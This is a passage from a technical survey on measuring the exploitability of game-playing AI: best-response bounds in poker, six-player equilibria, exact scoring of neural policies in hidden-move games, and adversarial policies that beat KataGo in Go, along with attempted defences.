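Lisý and Bowling ran LBR against four programs from the competitions of 2013 to 2016, including Slumbot and Act1, which finished second and third in 2016. A fifth program, Full Cards, used no card abstraction but was limited to four actions: fold, call, bet the pot, and bet everything. It also started with half as many chips as the others. The table gives LBR's average winnings in mbb.

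| LBR's options | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 | Full Cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call, all rounds | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| Also pot and all-in, last two rounds | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

With 97.5% confidence, each of the four competition programs could lose more than 3,180 mbb, over four times the 750 mbb it would lose by folding every hand. Yet the top three programs of 2016 had beaten each other by less than 24 mbb. The comparison with folding applies only to the worst case, because any sensible opponent wins 750 mbb from a player who always folds, while an opponent needs to know a great deal about Slumbot to win 4,000 mbb from it.

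The results also show which kind of abstraction weakened each program. The Hyperborean programs still lost about as much when LBR used only bets from their own abstract game, so most of their weakness came from grouping cards. Full Cards was weak because of its limited bet sizes. It beat LBR when LBR used only those sizes, but lost 2,403 mbb when LBR could use others, which the program had to treat as the nearest size in its abstract game.

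LBR follows the rules of poker, so on average it cannot win more than a best response would. Its winnings are therefore a lower bound on exploitability, apart from sampling error, but the bound is sometimes loose. When limited to the four actions that Full Cards included, LBR lost 536 mbb and so found no weakness, while an exact best response with the same four actions won 90 mbb.

LBR falls short of a true best response because it is greedy. Against a program that always calls, with 200 big blinds per player, the best response waits for all the cards and then bets everything if it is more likely than not to win. It bets half of the time and wins three quarters of those bets, for an average gain of 50 big blinds. LBR bets everything as soon as its chances exceed one half, and gains only 34 on average. If it has to wait until the third round of betting, it gains 49. Extra options can't reduce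 a true best response's winnings, but they can reduce LBR's by letting it bet too early. LBR won 619 mbb from Hyperborean 2013 with 56 bet sizes in every round, but 5,062 when it could only check or call in the first two.

### Six players and no equilibrium guarantee

Pluribus, a program by Brown and Sandholm (2019), played six-player no-limit hold'em. It learned through self-play with a form of CFR and searched ahead during each hand. CFR is not guaranteed to approach a Nash equilibrium in games with more than two players. Brown and Sandholm point out that finding an equilibrium in a three-player zero-sum game is at least as hard as in a two-player general-sum game. Any two-player game can be turned into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a player who makes no choices and whose payoff is the negative of the other two players' total.

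Even a player who had an exact equilibrium could not rely on it. In a two-player zero-sum game, equilibrium policies are interchangeable. If player 1 takes its policy from one equilibrium and player 2 from another, player 1 still guarantees itself at least the value $v$, and player 2 still holds player 1 to at most $v$, so the combination is also an equilibrium. For $\varepsilon$-equilibria, each player's guarantee can be worse by up to $2\varepsilon$, so the two players' gains from deviating add up to at most $4\varepsilon$.

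This fails with three players. Suppose each player chooses 0 or 1. If one player's choice differs from the other two, that player wins 2 and the others lose 1 each. If all three match, everyone gets 0. The choices (1, 0, 0) form an equilibrium, because the first player would get 0 instead of 2 by switching, and either of the others would still lose 1. By symmetry, (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are also equilibria. If each player independently computes an equilibrium and happens to find the one in which it wins, all three choose 1 and get 0. Any of them could then gain 2 by switching, so the joint policy has an ε of 2 even though each player's choice came from an exact equilibrium.

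An equilibrium policy also does not protect a player from two opponents who act together. If one always plays 0 and the other always plays 1, the third player loses 1 whatever it plays.

The two tests of Pluribus against professionals bear on different questions. In one, according to Carnegie Mellon University, each professional played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program. In the other, Pluribus played 10,000 hands at a table with five professionals drawn from a group of 13. Pluribus came out ahead in both.

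The first test resembles the ε-Nash condition, since one player deviates while five follow a fixed joint policy. The professionals were in effect searching for a profitable deviation and did not find one, but 5,000 hands is a short search. Even with the standard deviation of limit hold'em, a less variable game, an uncorrected average over 5,000 hands has a standard error of 71 mbb, more than a professional's target of 50. In the second test, the five opponents did not follow Pluribus's joint policy, so an equilibrium guarantee would not have applied even if Pluribus had one. Pluribus's success in that test is evidence about how these professionals play and about its skill against them.

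### What equilibrium play leaves unearned

Cepheus wins from weaker players without trying to exploit them, because they make mistakes that lose money against any sound policy. On a public website, it won an average of 170 mbb over 3.6 million hands. Bowling and colleagues divided players with at least 500 hands into five groups by skill, using separate hands for ranking and measurement so that luck would not distort the results. Cepheus won 225 mbb from the weakest group and 87 from the strongest.

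Cepheus could have won far more from some of the older programs. It won 19 mbb against Hyperborean 2009, where a best response wins 441, and 27 against Hyperborean 2007, where a best response wins 298. These best responses require complete knowledge of the opponent's policy, so no real player could expect to win the whole difference. Still, PULPO won the part of the 2010 competition that rewarded total winnings against all opponents, even though it was one of the most exploitable entrants.

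In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained an agent to recover some of these winnings from observation alone, by reading a record of all previous hands against the same opponent. During training it played against earlier versions of itself and deliberately flawed players, such as ones that bet too often or too rarely. In Leduc hold'em, it won about 1.0 big blind per hand from the flawed players, while an agent trained only by self-play against its strongest past versions won about 0.5. In Kuhn poker the figures were about 0.38 and 0.03. Hiding the record of earlier hands from the finished agent cut its winnings by roughly half, so recognising the opponent accounted for much of the gain.

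These gains are larger than the 0.106 big blinds that Caen and colleagues measured in Leduc, but the two studies used different opponents, and the gain depends mostly on how badly the opponents play. The flawed players also never changed their behaviour, whereas a cleverer opponent could feign a weakness for a few hundred low-stakes hands and then punish the agent's response to it. Murgoci and colleagues report that their agent lost nothing against equilibrium players, but equilibrium players do not set such traps. In a game as small as Leduc, a designer can check for them by computing a best response to the adapted policy before using it, as Li and Huang do. In no-limit hold'em, the designer would have to use a search such as LBR, which can find some traps but may miss others.

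## Neural policies scored by exact exploitability

Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that computes exact best responses to neural policies in five games smaller than no-limit hold'em, so the exploitability scores do not depend on the quality of a search. They trained policies with seven learning algorithms, in 7,000 runs, and scored each one. The algorithms adapted from methods proven to converge did no better than generic reinforcement learning, and most did much worse.

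### Five games with hidden moves or dice

Earlier papers mostly reported exact exploitability for tiny games such as Leduc hold'em, which has 936 information states when suits are counted separately. A learner visits each of these states many times, so a good score mainly shows that it plays precisely in a few familiar situations. In a large game, the learner must also play well in situations it has never seen.

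Four of the five games are played on a 3×3 board, and the players cannot see each other's moves. Two of these are phantom tic-tac-toe and Dark Hex, a version of Hex, in which one player tries to connect the top and bottom edges and the other the left and right. In both, a player who picks an occupied cell finds this out and picks again. The other two are the *abrupt* versions of these games, in which the player loses the turn instead. The fifth game is liar's dice, in which two players take turns raising a claim about how many dice in both hands show a certain face, until one of them challenges the claim.

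| Game | States | Information states | Value to the first player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's dice, two five-sided dice each | 236 million | 15.7 million | 0.018 |
| Dark Hex | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 1.000 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 0.384 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 0.667 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 0.550 |

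The figure for liar's dice is $15 \times 2^{20}$, or 15.7 million. A player can have any of 15 rolls, and the 20 possible claims have a fixed order, so any subset of them is a possible history.

A win scores 1 and a loss −1. Exploitability here is half the sum of the deviation gains, so it ranges from 0 to 1. At 0.2, a perfect opponent who alternates seats averages 0.2 points per game, for example by winning 60% of games and losing 40%.

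Dark Hex is a special case because the first player can always win, even without seeing the opponent's pieces. Rudolph and colleagues give a deterministic strategy and check with one calculation that it always beats a uniformly random opponent. A random opponent plays every possible sequence of moves some of the time, so no opponent can beat the strategy. Exploitability therefore depends only on how often a perfect opponent can beat the learned first player, and the second player's policy has no effect on it.

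### An exact best response in under a minute

The calculation follows each player's own choices and observations without storing the billions of states. It finds player 1's best response to a fixed policy of player 2 as follows.

1. Convert player 2's policy into a list with one entry for each action at each information state. The entry is the probability that player 2 makes all of its own choices up to and including that action.
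2. For each action at each of player 1's information states, add up the payoffs of the endings that directly follow. Weight each ending by the probability that chance and player 2 do their part in bringing it about.
3. Start from player 1's last decisions. At each information state pick the action with the highest total, and add this total to the earlier action that led there.

Suppose player 1 has to choose between two cells, and player 2's hidden piece is in one of two places, with weights 0.06 and 0.04. The first cell wins in the first case and loses in the second, for a total of 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.02. The second cell draws in both cases, for a total of 0. Player 1 cannot tell the two cases apart, so the best response has to choose the same cell in both, and it chooses the first because its total is higher.

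This representation is about 1,000 times smaller than the game tree. On a 24-core machine, the best-response calculation took 11 seconds for liar's dice, 27 for each kind of tic-tac-toe and 47 for each kind of Dark Hex. OpenSpiel's standard routine ran out of memory on all five games, with 256 gigabytes available.

### Seven algorithms and 7,000 runs

Three of the algorithms replace parts of a convergent method with neural networks. Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) approximates *fictitious play*, in which each player repeatedly computes a best response to the average of the opponent's past policies. PSRO is the procedure used above for network defence. ESCHER is a version of counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) that uses neural networks to estimate the regrets.

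A fourth algorithm, regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD), penalises departures from a reference policy and periodically replaces the reference with the current policy. The remaining three are generic *policy gradient* methods, which adjust a network so that actions with better results become more likely. They are proximal policy optimisation (PPO), phasic policy gradient (PPG) and magnetic mirror descent (MMD).

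Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 random settings for each pair of algorithm and game, with three random seeds per setting, for a total of 5,250 runs. They then ran the five best settings for each pair with ten new seeds, adding 1,750 runs. They needed new seeds because the best score among 50 settings is usually due partly to chance. Every run lasted 10 million steps and used a network with three layers of 512 units.

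| Algorithm | Based on | Exact exploitability compared with the generic methods |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, PPG, MMD | Generic policy gradients | Lowest overall, and roughly equal to one another |
| R-NaD | Regularised learning | Close or equal in a few cases, usually worse |
| NFSP | Fictitious play | Close or equal in a few cases, usually worse |
| PSRO | Double oracle, the exact version of PSRO | Poor in three board games, with occasional success in Dark Hex |
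| ESCHER | CFR | Far worse in all five games |

In Dark Hex, some PSRO runs reached an exact equilibrium, but the same settings failed with other seeds. This fits the structure of the game, because a single deterministic policy is enough for the first player and PSRO only has to find it once.

Matches between the trained policies gave a similar ranking. Rudolph and colleagues trust the matches less, because policies can beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

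### Why policy gradients had seemed to fail

Simple self-play with policy gradients tends to cycle, and earlier papers used PPO mostly as a weak baseline. MMD avoids the cycling with two penalties. In a one-shot game, it chooses the next policy as

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,q(a) - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho) - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t),$$

where $q(a)$ is the value of action $a$ and KL measures how far one distribution is from another. The first penalty pulls the policy towards a fixed policy $\rho$, and the second limits the size of each change. If $\rho$ is uniform, the first penalty amounts to an entropy bonus, as in the regularised methods discussed earlier.

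In the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, multiplicative weights moved away from uniform play. Starting from the same policy, (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), with the same step size, MMD with $\alpha = 0.2$ moves to about (0.47, 0.32, 0.21). The product of the three probabilities rises from 0.0313 to 0.0318, whereas it fell under multiplicative weights.

PPO also has an entropy bonus and a limit on the size of updates, so Rudolph and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had set the bonus too low. Seven popular software libraries set the bonus's default coefficient between 0 and 0.01. In the new experiments, coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2 gave the lowest average exploitability. The explanation is plausible, but Rudolph and colleagues did not repeat the earlier studies with a larger bonus.

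### What the convergence theorems assume

The theorems behind fictitious play, double oracle and CFR apply to algorithms that calculate exactly over a complete table of information states. Rudolph and colleagues ran such tabular algorithms on the four board games for 512 iterations. The table compares their results with those of PSRO, which uses neural networks. For PSRO, it gives the 10th-percentile and median exploitability across settings, where lower is better.

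| Game | Fictitious play, tabular | CFR, tabular | Discounted CFR, tabular | PSRO, best 10% | PSRO, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Hex | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.193 | 0.030 | 0.001 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.000 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.287 | 0.016 | 0.000 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

CFR works very well here, especially the discounted variant, which gives old regrets less weight. CFR's theorem is sound, so ESCHER's failure must come from replacing the exact calculations. The neural versions of CFR drop several of the theorem's assumptions at once.

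Double oracle and PSRO share a stopping test that proves an equilibrium only if the best responses are exact. If a learned response falls short of the true best response by up to δ, the test shows only that the deviation gain is at most δ. Nobody knows δ for a trained network, so passing the test gives no known bound on the deviation gain.

Fictitious play and double oracle can both need very many iterations. In the table above, fictitious play used exact best responses, yet its exploitability after 512 iterations was still 0.10 to 0.29 in three of the games. With a fixed number of training steps, training each response for longer makes it more accurate but leaves room for fewer responses. At ten moves per game, a response trained for 160,000 games uses 1.6 million steps, so 10 million steps allow about six responses, or three per player. When Rudolph and colleagues multiplied the training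 time per response by twenty, PSRO got worse in all four board games. In abrupt Dark Hex, for example, the exploitability of the best 10% of settings rose from 0.75 to 0.93.

**Accurate averaging.** The guarantees for fictitious play and CFR apply to the average policy. NFSP trains a second network to imitate that average from a stored sample of past decisions, which introduces the imitation errors discussed earlier for certified mixtures. PSRO avoids these errors by storing the policies themselves.

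**No sampling or approximation error.** CFR needs the value of every action in every information state. A learner that samples games can correct for rare events by dividing their sampled values by their probability, but the estimates vary widely. If an event has probability 0.001 and contributes 1 to the true value, the estimate is 1,000 in an average of one game per thousand and 0 in the rest, with a standard deviation of about 32. ESCHER avoids this correction by collecting data with a fixed, uniformly random policy, but that policy seldom reaches the positions that good players reach.

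The networks also have to generalise, because 10 million steps would cover only 37% of the information states in abrupt Dark Hex even if every step reached a new one.

Policy gradients also have sampling and approximation errors, but they have fewer sources of error overall because they do not need to solve a full learning problem in every iteration or reconstruct an average. The experiments do not show which violated assumption hurt each of the other algorithms most.

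### Limits of the comparison

Rudolph and colleagues do not claim that policy gradients are better in general. They tested only five games, four of them rather similar. They tried one version each of fictitious play, double oracle and CFR, although dozens of neural variants exist, particularly of PSRO. The random settings stayed within a factor of about eight of the defaults for most parameters, so the search would have missed good settings outside that range. In preliminary experiments, all the algorithms were still improving after 10 million steps, so longer training might change the ranking.

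They were also testing their own hypothesis, so they published their code and every run. The policy gradient methods probably benefited from their default entropy coefficient of 0.05, which came from earlier work on MMD in such games, while NFSP's defaults came from an example for Leduc. But ESCHER did badly even though its main defaults came from the original ESCHER experiments on phantom tic-tac-toe and a larger Dark Hex.

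### Learned attackers and what they miss

The original study of MMD used trained attackers and found exploitabilities of at least 0.15 in phantom tic-tac-toe and at least 0.20 in abrupt Dark Hex. Rudolph and colleagues got about 0.14 and 0.20 with their own version of MMD and took this as a sign that their code was correct. The agreement doesn't show that the attackers were strong, since both studies could have missed the same weaknesses. Rudolph and colleagues did not work out how far these approximate figures fall below the exact ones.

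In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) used learned attackers to evaluate Solly, a program that plays a reduced form of Liar's Poker. Each player holds three random digits from 1 to 3 and bids on how often a digit occurs across all hands. If everyone else challenges a bid, the bidder may raise it once before the hands are revealed. Solly learned by self-play with R-NaD, including in a three-player version of the game with about $10^{17}$ states.

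They trained attackers against copies of Solly saved at different stages of training. Each attacker was a small network with three layers of 64 units, trained for a million steps by deep Q-learning. In the three-player game, where the most anyone can win is 2 units per round, attackers won about 1.0 per round against an early copy and about 0.25 against later copies.

The falling curve could mean that Solly became less exploitable, or that its remaining weaknesses became too hard for this attacker to find. Dewey and colleagues call the score a lower bound and report that an attacker with layers four times as large did no better. Network size is therefore unlikely to be the bottleneck, but training time or exploration could be. Suppose an attacker picks a random action 10% of the time, has ten actions to choose from, and can exploit a weakness only by making three particular bids that currently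 look bad to it. It would make all three by chance about once in a million rounds. At five steps per round, a million steps contain 200,000 rounds, so it would probably never try the combination.

The attackers' successes are more informative. The three players' payoffs add up to zero, so a player who follows Solly's policy earns 0 on average over the three seats. An attacker's score of 0.25 therefore means that ε is at least about 0.25, which is not negligible. In the two-player game, an attacker won 12 units per 100 hands from Solly, with a standard error of 3. Elite human players won 4 per 100, with a standard error of 10, so the matches against people were too short to reveal a weakness of this size.

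An exact calculation could have tested the attacker. If players cannot raise their own bids, the two-player game has 18 possible bids and 10 distinct hands, or about $10 \times 2^{18} = 2.6$ million information states. That is fewer than in any of the five benchmark games, so one could train the attacker on this version and measure how much of the true exploitability it finds.

### Checking the strength of an attacker

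*NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) presents a method that learns a model of a game and trains policies inside it. Two of the test games, Goofspiel with 13 cards and Battleship on a 5×5 board, were too large for exact scores. For each seat, Holeček and Lisý trained ten PPO attackers with different seeds against each policy, which made the attackers somewhat easier to judge. They let each attacker play 100,000 games and took the highest average payoff. The table gives the sum over the two seats at the end of training, next to the result of averaging over the attackers instead.

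| Training method | Goofspiel, best attacker | Goofspiel, average attacker | Battleship, best attacker | Battleship, average attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.73 | 0.68 | 1.02 | 0.83 |
| NashDreamer with MMD | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| R-NaD | 0.36 | 0.28 | 1.16 | 0.94 |
| NashDreamer with R-NaD | 0.17 | 0.09 | 1.17 | 0.91 |

In Goofspiel, the best of ten learned attackers beat the average one by 0.05 to 0.08 against every policy tested. That gap hardly matters for a policy that loses 0.73, but against the strongest policy, the average attacker won only about half as much as the best one. Learned attackers are therefore least reliable for the policies a designer would most like to certify, and even the best of ten may be well short of a true best response.

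Holeček and Lisý add a simple test for failed attacker training. The best deviation always earns at least as much as the player's existing policy, so an attacker that earns less must have been poorly trained. With average attackers, this happened for two of the ten Goofspiel policies trained by NashDreamer with R-NaD, the least exploitable group. The test catches only gross failures, because an attacker that gains 0.01 passes even when a gain of 0.50 is available.

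These results also suggest that the ranking of algorithms depends on the game. R-NaD seems much better than MMD in Goofspiel, unlike in most of the comparisons by Rudolph and colleagues. But Holeček and Lisý did not tune MMD for each game. The exploitability figures are also lower bounds, so R-NaD's policies may be more exploitable than they look.

Exact scores can also show weaknesses that don't appear in match results. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, used a language model to write and improve game-playing programs, and selected them by their results against other programs. Adding a component that guessed the hidden cards or dice from an opponent's actions raised exploitability from 0.91 to 1.21 in Leduc poker and from 0.47 to 0.57 in a small version of liar's dice. An opponent who knows how the program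 guesses can mislead it, but the opponents used for selection had not done so.

### Policies trained inside a learned model

NashDreamer is meant for settings where real interactions are hard to collect, such as a slow network simulator. It records complete games, trains a neural model to predict observations, rewards and chance events, and then trains the policies on imaginary games generated by that model. In phantom tic-tac-toe, it matched ordinary R-NaD's final exploitability with about a quarter as many real games.

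A policy trained this way can be an exact equilibrium of the model and still be exploitable in the real game. Holeček and Lisý use a version of rock-paper-scissors in which every result involving paper counts double. If a model left out the doubling, uniform play would be unexploitable in the model, but in the real game each player could gain 1/3 by always playing scissors. Computing a best response inside the model would not reveal this gain, because the computation would use the same wrong payoffs.

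They therefore score policies in the true game. They query the network at every real information state and compute both best responses over the full game tree, with the true chance probabilities. They report the sum of the two deviation gains, so their figures are twice those of Rudolph and colleagues for the same joint policy.

The model has to be trained on both players' actions. If it is trained on only one player's, it cannot separate the game's rules from the opponent's strategy, and its predictions become wrong when that strategy changes. In the rock-paper-scissors game, such a model's reward prediction error grew to about 1.0 during training, while a model trained on both players' actions learned the payoffs perfectly.

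NashDreamer's convergence theorem assumes that the model is correct and stays fixed, and that R-NaD runs without approximation. In practice the model keeps changing while the policies learn. It may not even be approaching a correct model of the game, because the training loss includes a penalty on information about chance events. Holeček and Lisý construct a game with 101 equally likely chance outcomes in which a correct model has a loss of about 5.08. A model that ignores the outcomes and predicts averages has a loss of at most 0.94, so training favours the wrong model.

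Something similar happened in Leduc. With the default settings, the model assigned about 43% of its probability for chance events to impossible outcomes, and the policies were more exploitable than those trained without a model. Tuning reduced this share to 7%, although the model could still deal the same card to both players.

However, errors in the model did not reliably predict exploitability. One variant wrongly revealed the two private cards on successive turns instead of dealing both at the start, but policies trained in it scored almost as well as those from the tuned model. Another variant distinguished all 30 possible deals, yet late in training its policies were the most exploitable of the four variants tested.

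## Go programs beaten by opponents trained against them

Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, so nobody can compute the exploitability of a Go program exactly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) instead trained opponents specifically to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their best attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo was set to play well above the level of the best humans, although amateurs can beat the attacker.

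In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling the last empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. White receives bonus points, the *komi*, for moving second. These experiments used a komi of 6.5, which rules out ties.

### Training against a fixed program

KataGo learned by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses the network to look ahead. The number of *visits*, roughly the number of positions searched before each move, largely determines how well it plays. Wang and colleagues estimate that the version they attacked plays like a weak professional without search and better than any human with about 128 visits or more.

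The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. KataGo's policy stayed fixed, so finding a best response was a single-agent problem. The attacker started as a small network with random weights.

1. It played complete games against KataGo and learned only from its own moves.
2. It chose each move by a search with 600 visits. Whenever it was KataGo's turn within the search, it drew the reply from KataGo's own network.
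3. Once it won more than half of its games (later three quarters), it moved on to a more recent version of KataGo. After reaching the latest version, it faced more and more search, up to 131,072 visits.

The second step treats KataGo as if it played without searching. Simulating KataGo's search would be more accurate but very slow, because a single move by the attacker would take about 2.5 million evaluations when KataGo uses 4,096 visits.

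The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by tricking it into passing too early. Wang and colleagues then changed KataGo's code so that it could pass only when passing no longer affected the result. The first attacker lost every game against this version, so they trained a second one. Training it took 2,223 V100 GPU-days, about 14% of the compute they estimate was used to train KataGo. It trained on about a million games, less than 2% as many as KataGo.

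### The weakness and its spread

The second attacker builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's stones form a closed ring, which the attacker then surrounds and eventually captures. A human player would see the danger and could usually save the ring by capturing the group inside it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

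Without further training, the attacker also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs. The strategy is simple enough for people to use. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and won 14 of 15 against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also beat the bot after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt. Wang reported in an online comment that the Chinese program Golaxy misjudged rings in test positions. This is weaker evidence, because an attacker would still have to create such a position in a game.

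### From a win rate to a bound on epsilon

These results are found deviations, so they bound ε from below. To calculate the bound, count a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and take the joint policy in which KataGo plays both colours. Let $b$ be the probability that black wins when KataGo plays itself, and let $p_B$ and $p_W$ be the attacker's win rates as black and as white. The deviation gains of the two players are at least $p_B - b$ and $p_W - (1-b)$. The larger gain is at least the average of the two, so

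$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{p_B + p_W}{2} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

The unknown $b$ cancels if the attacker plays both colours equally often, so it doesn't matter whether the komi favours one colour. Results for a single colour could mislead. On 7×7 and 8×8 boards, with the komi that Wang and colleagues used there, KataGo always wins as black against itself, so an attacker that always wins as black does no better than KataGo would.

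The table applies the formula to the second attacker, assuming an even split of colours. The last column subtracts a margin for sampling error, calculated with the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, of 0.039 for 1,000 games and 0.173 for 50.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate | Estimated gain | Lower bound on ε, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
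| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% | 0.22 | 0.05 |

The average gain over the two colours cannot exceed 0.5, so KataGo at 4,096 visits is nearly as exploitable as a program can be. Its exploitability is about 0.95 or more on the 0-to-1 scale that Rudolph and colleagues use for their board games.

More search helps KataGo, but ten million visits take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. When Wang and colleagues had KataGo use a billion visits on five positions where it had made its losing mistake at a million, it still chose a losing move in all five.

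The attacker's 6.1% win rate against Leela Zero suggests that Leela Zero shares a weakness with KataGo. It gives no positive lower bound on Leela Zero's ε, however, because a copy of Leela Zero would do better by winning half its games. The result is still remarkable because the attacker plays the rest of the game so badly.

The bound also depends on the rules. The first attacker held one corner and scattered stones elsewhere, then passed as soon as KataGo did, which ended the game. Human players would agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them before counting, so KataGo would win. The computer rules in the experiment left them on the board, so KataGo got no points for the area around them. KataGo had trained under these rules and was set to use them, so the attack is a real profitable deviation, but only in that version of Go. The ring attack depends much less on scoring because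 it captures KataGo's stones during play.

### Why a high rating gives no upper bound

Go ratings usually follow the Elo system, which gives each player one number. A player rated $D$ points above another should win with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}.$$

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 512 visits has a rating of about 4,500, compared with 3,845 for the top human player at the time. Under the Elo formula, that player would have about a 2% chance of winning a game against KataGo.

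No single rating on this scale can describe the attacker's results. To win 97.3% of games against KataGo, the attacker would need a rating about 620 points higher than KataGo's, or more than 5,100. Yet in over 2,300 games against the public it ranked around 17 kyu, the level of a novice, while KataGo beats everyone except the attacker.

Exploitability depends on the worst opponent a program could meet, which a rating averaged over past opponents may not reflect. Suppose a program has won 99% of 10,000 rated games. If ten of those games had been against an attacker that always wins, its win rate would have fallen by at most 0.1 percentage points. Yet the attacker gains 0.5 over a copy of the program, which would win only half its games against the original. Finding such an attacker can therefore raise the lower bound on ε from zero to nearly its maximum while barely changing the program's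 rating.

Playing many games against strong opponents doesn't solve this problem if none of them is looking for the weakness. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited it this way. Self-play is similarly limited because the program plays only opponents that share its blind spots.

### Three defences

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three ways to remove the weakness and trained new attackers against each defended program.

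**Training on example positions.** From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions with rings. By May 2023, KataGo won 94.1% of games against the original attacker even without search, according to the website *Adversarial policies in Go*. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further and raised its win rate to 47% against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues attacked KataGo networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which had trained on such positions for much longer.

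Tseng and colleagues started from KataGo's 2022 network and alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the new KataGo. When training KataGo, they used the attacker in 18% of games and self-play in the rest, to preserve its general strength. After nine rounds, KataGo reliably beat all the attackers it had trained against. They then trained a tenth-generation attacker, starting from the previous one, and another starting from an early version of the original attacker.

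Most or all of the programs that lost to ring attacks used convolutional networks, which build up information about the board from small neighbourhoods. Such a network might fail to recognise a large ring as a single group. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. With enough search, the program reached roughly the level of top professionals.

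The last column of the table gives the attacker's total training compute as a share of the defended program's. The attacker's total includes the compute used to train any earlier attacker it started from.

| Defence | New attack | Visits by the defended program | Attacker's win rate | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Example positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
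| Example positions, May 2024 | Large ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, from the last attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, from an early attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

All of these attacks use rings except the gift attack, in which KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones for no good reason and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. A KataGo developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the study, explained that this rule hardly ever affects the correct move. The network seems to have learned to ignore the rule.

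Training on rings does not remove the weakness, and the same developer suggested that this is because rings vary so much. They can differ in size, in the groups inside and around them, and in how many empty points each group has left. Self-play rarely produces any of the enormous number of combinations. Even after KataGo learns from the examples it sees, an attacker needs to find only one variation that it still misjudges.

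The attacker's 42% win rate after nine rounds does not prove that ε is positive at 65,536 visits, because it is below 50%. The same attacker won 59% at 4,096 visits, which suggests a gain of about 0.09 over an even result. The attacker that started from an early version won only 4% at that setting, so testing with it alone would have made the program look safe. That attacker's training had stalled, but the original ring attacker also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly learned to beat KataGo with search.

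The problem remains unsolved in the published tests. The conference version of *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* appeared in 2025, but the newest network it attacked dates from May 2024, so its results may not hold for later ones. It mentions a hybrid convolutional-transformer network that was more robust on a set of ring positions but still vulnerable. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still cites the original win rate of over 97% as an example of attackers defeating strong programs. It describes such attacks as resource-intensive and proposes a method that needs fewer resources, which searches for situations a policy handles badly instead of training an opponent.

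Both Go studies suggest that methods such as PSRO or regularised Nash dynamics might produce more robust programs. But in smaller games, where scores were computed exactly, these two methods usually did worse than generic policy gradients, which gives some reason for doubt.

### The attacker's compute as a measure of robustness

When nobody can bound ε from above, a designer may instead ask how much compute an attacker would need to learn to beat the program. Tseng and colleagues use this as one of their definitions of robustness, calling a program robust if the attacker needs a large amount.

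This suits a designer who expects owners to weigh the resources a rewrite takes against the gain. But the designer needs a lower bound on the resources an attack requires, and an experiment that finds an attack gives only an upper bound, because a better training method might find one with fewer.

The compute needed for an attack also depends on what the attacker already has. The attacker that beat the May 2024 network used 9% as much compute as that network's training, but most of this went into earlier attackers, and the final stage took only 293 GPU-days, or 0.7%. For the vision transformer, which had trained only briefly, the final stage alone took 73% as much compute as the program's training. Once somebody has found an attack, others may be able to copy it with almost no compute, as the human players did.

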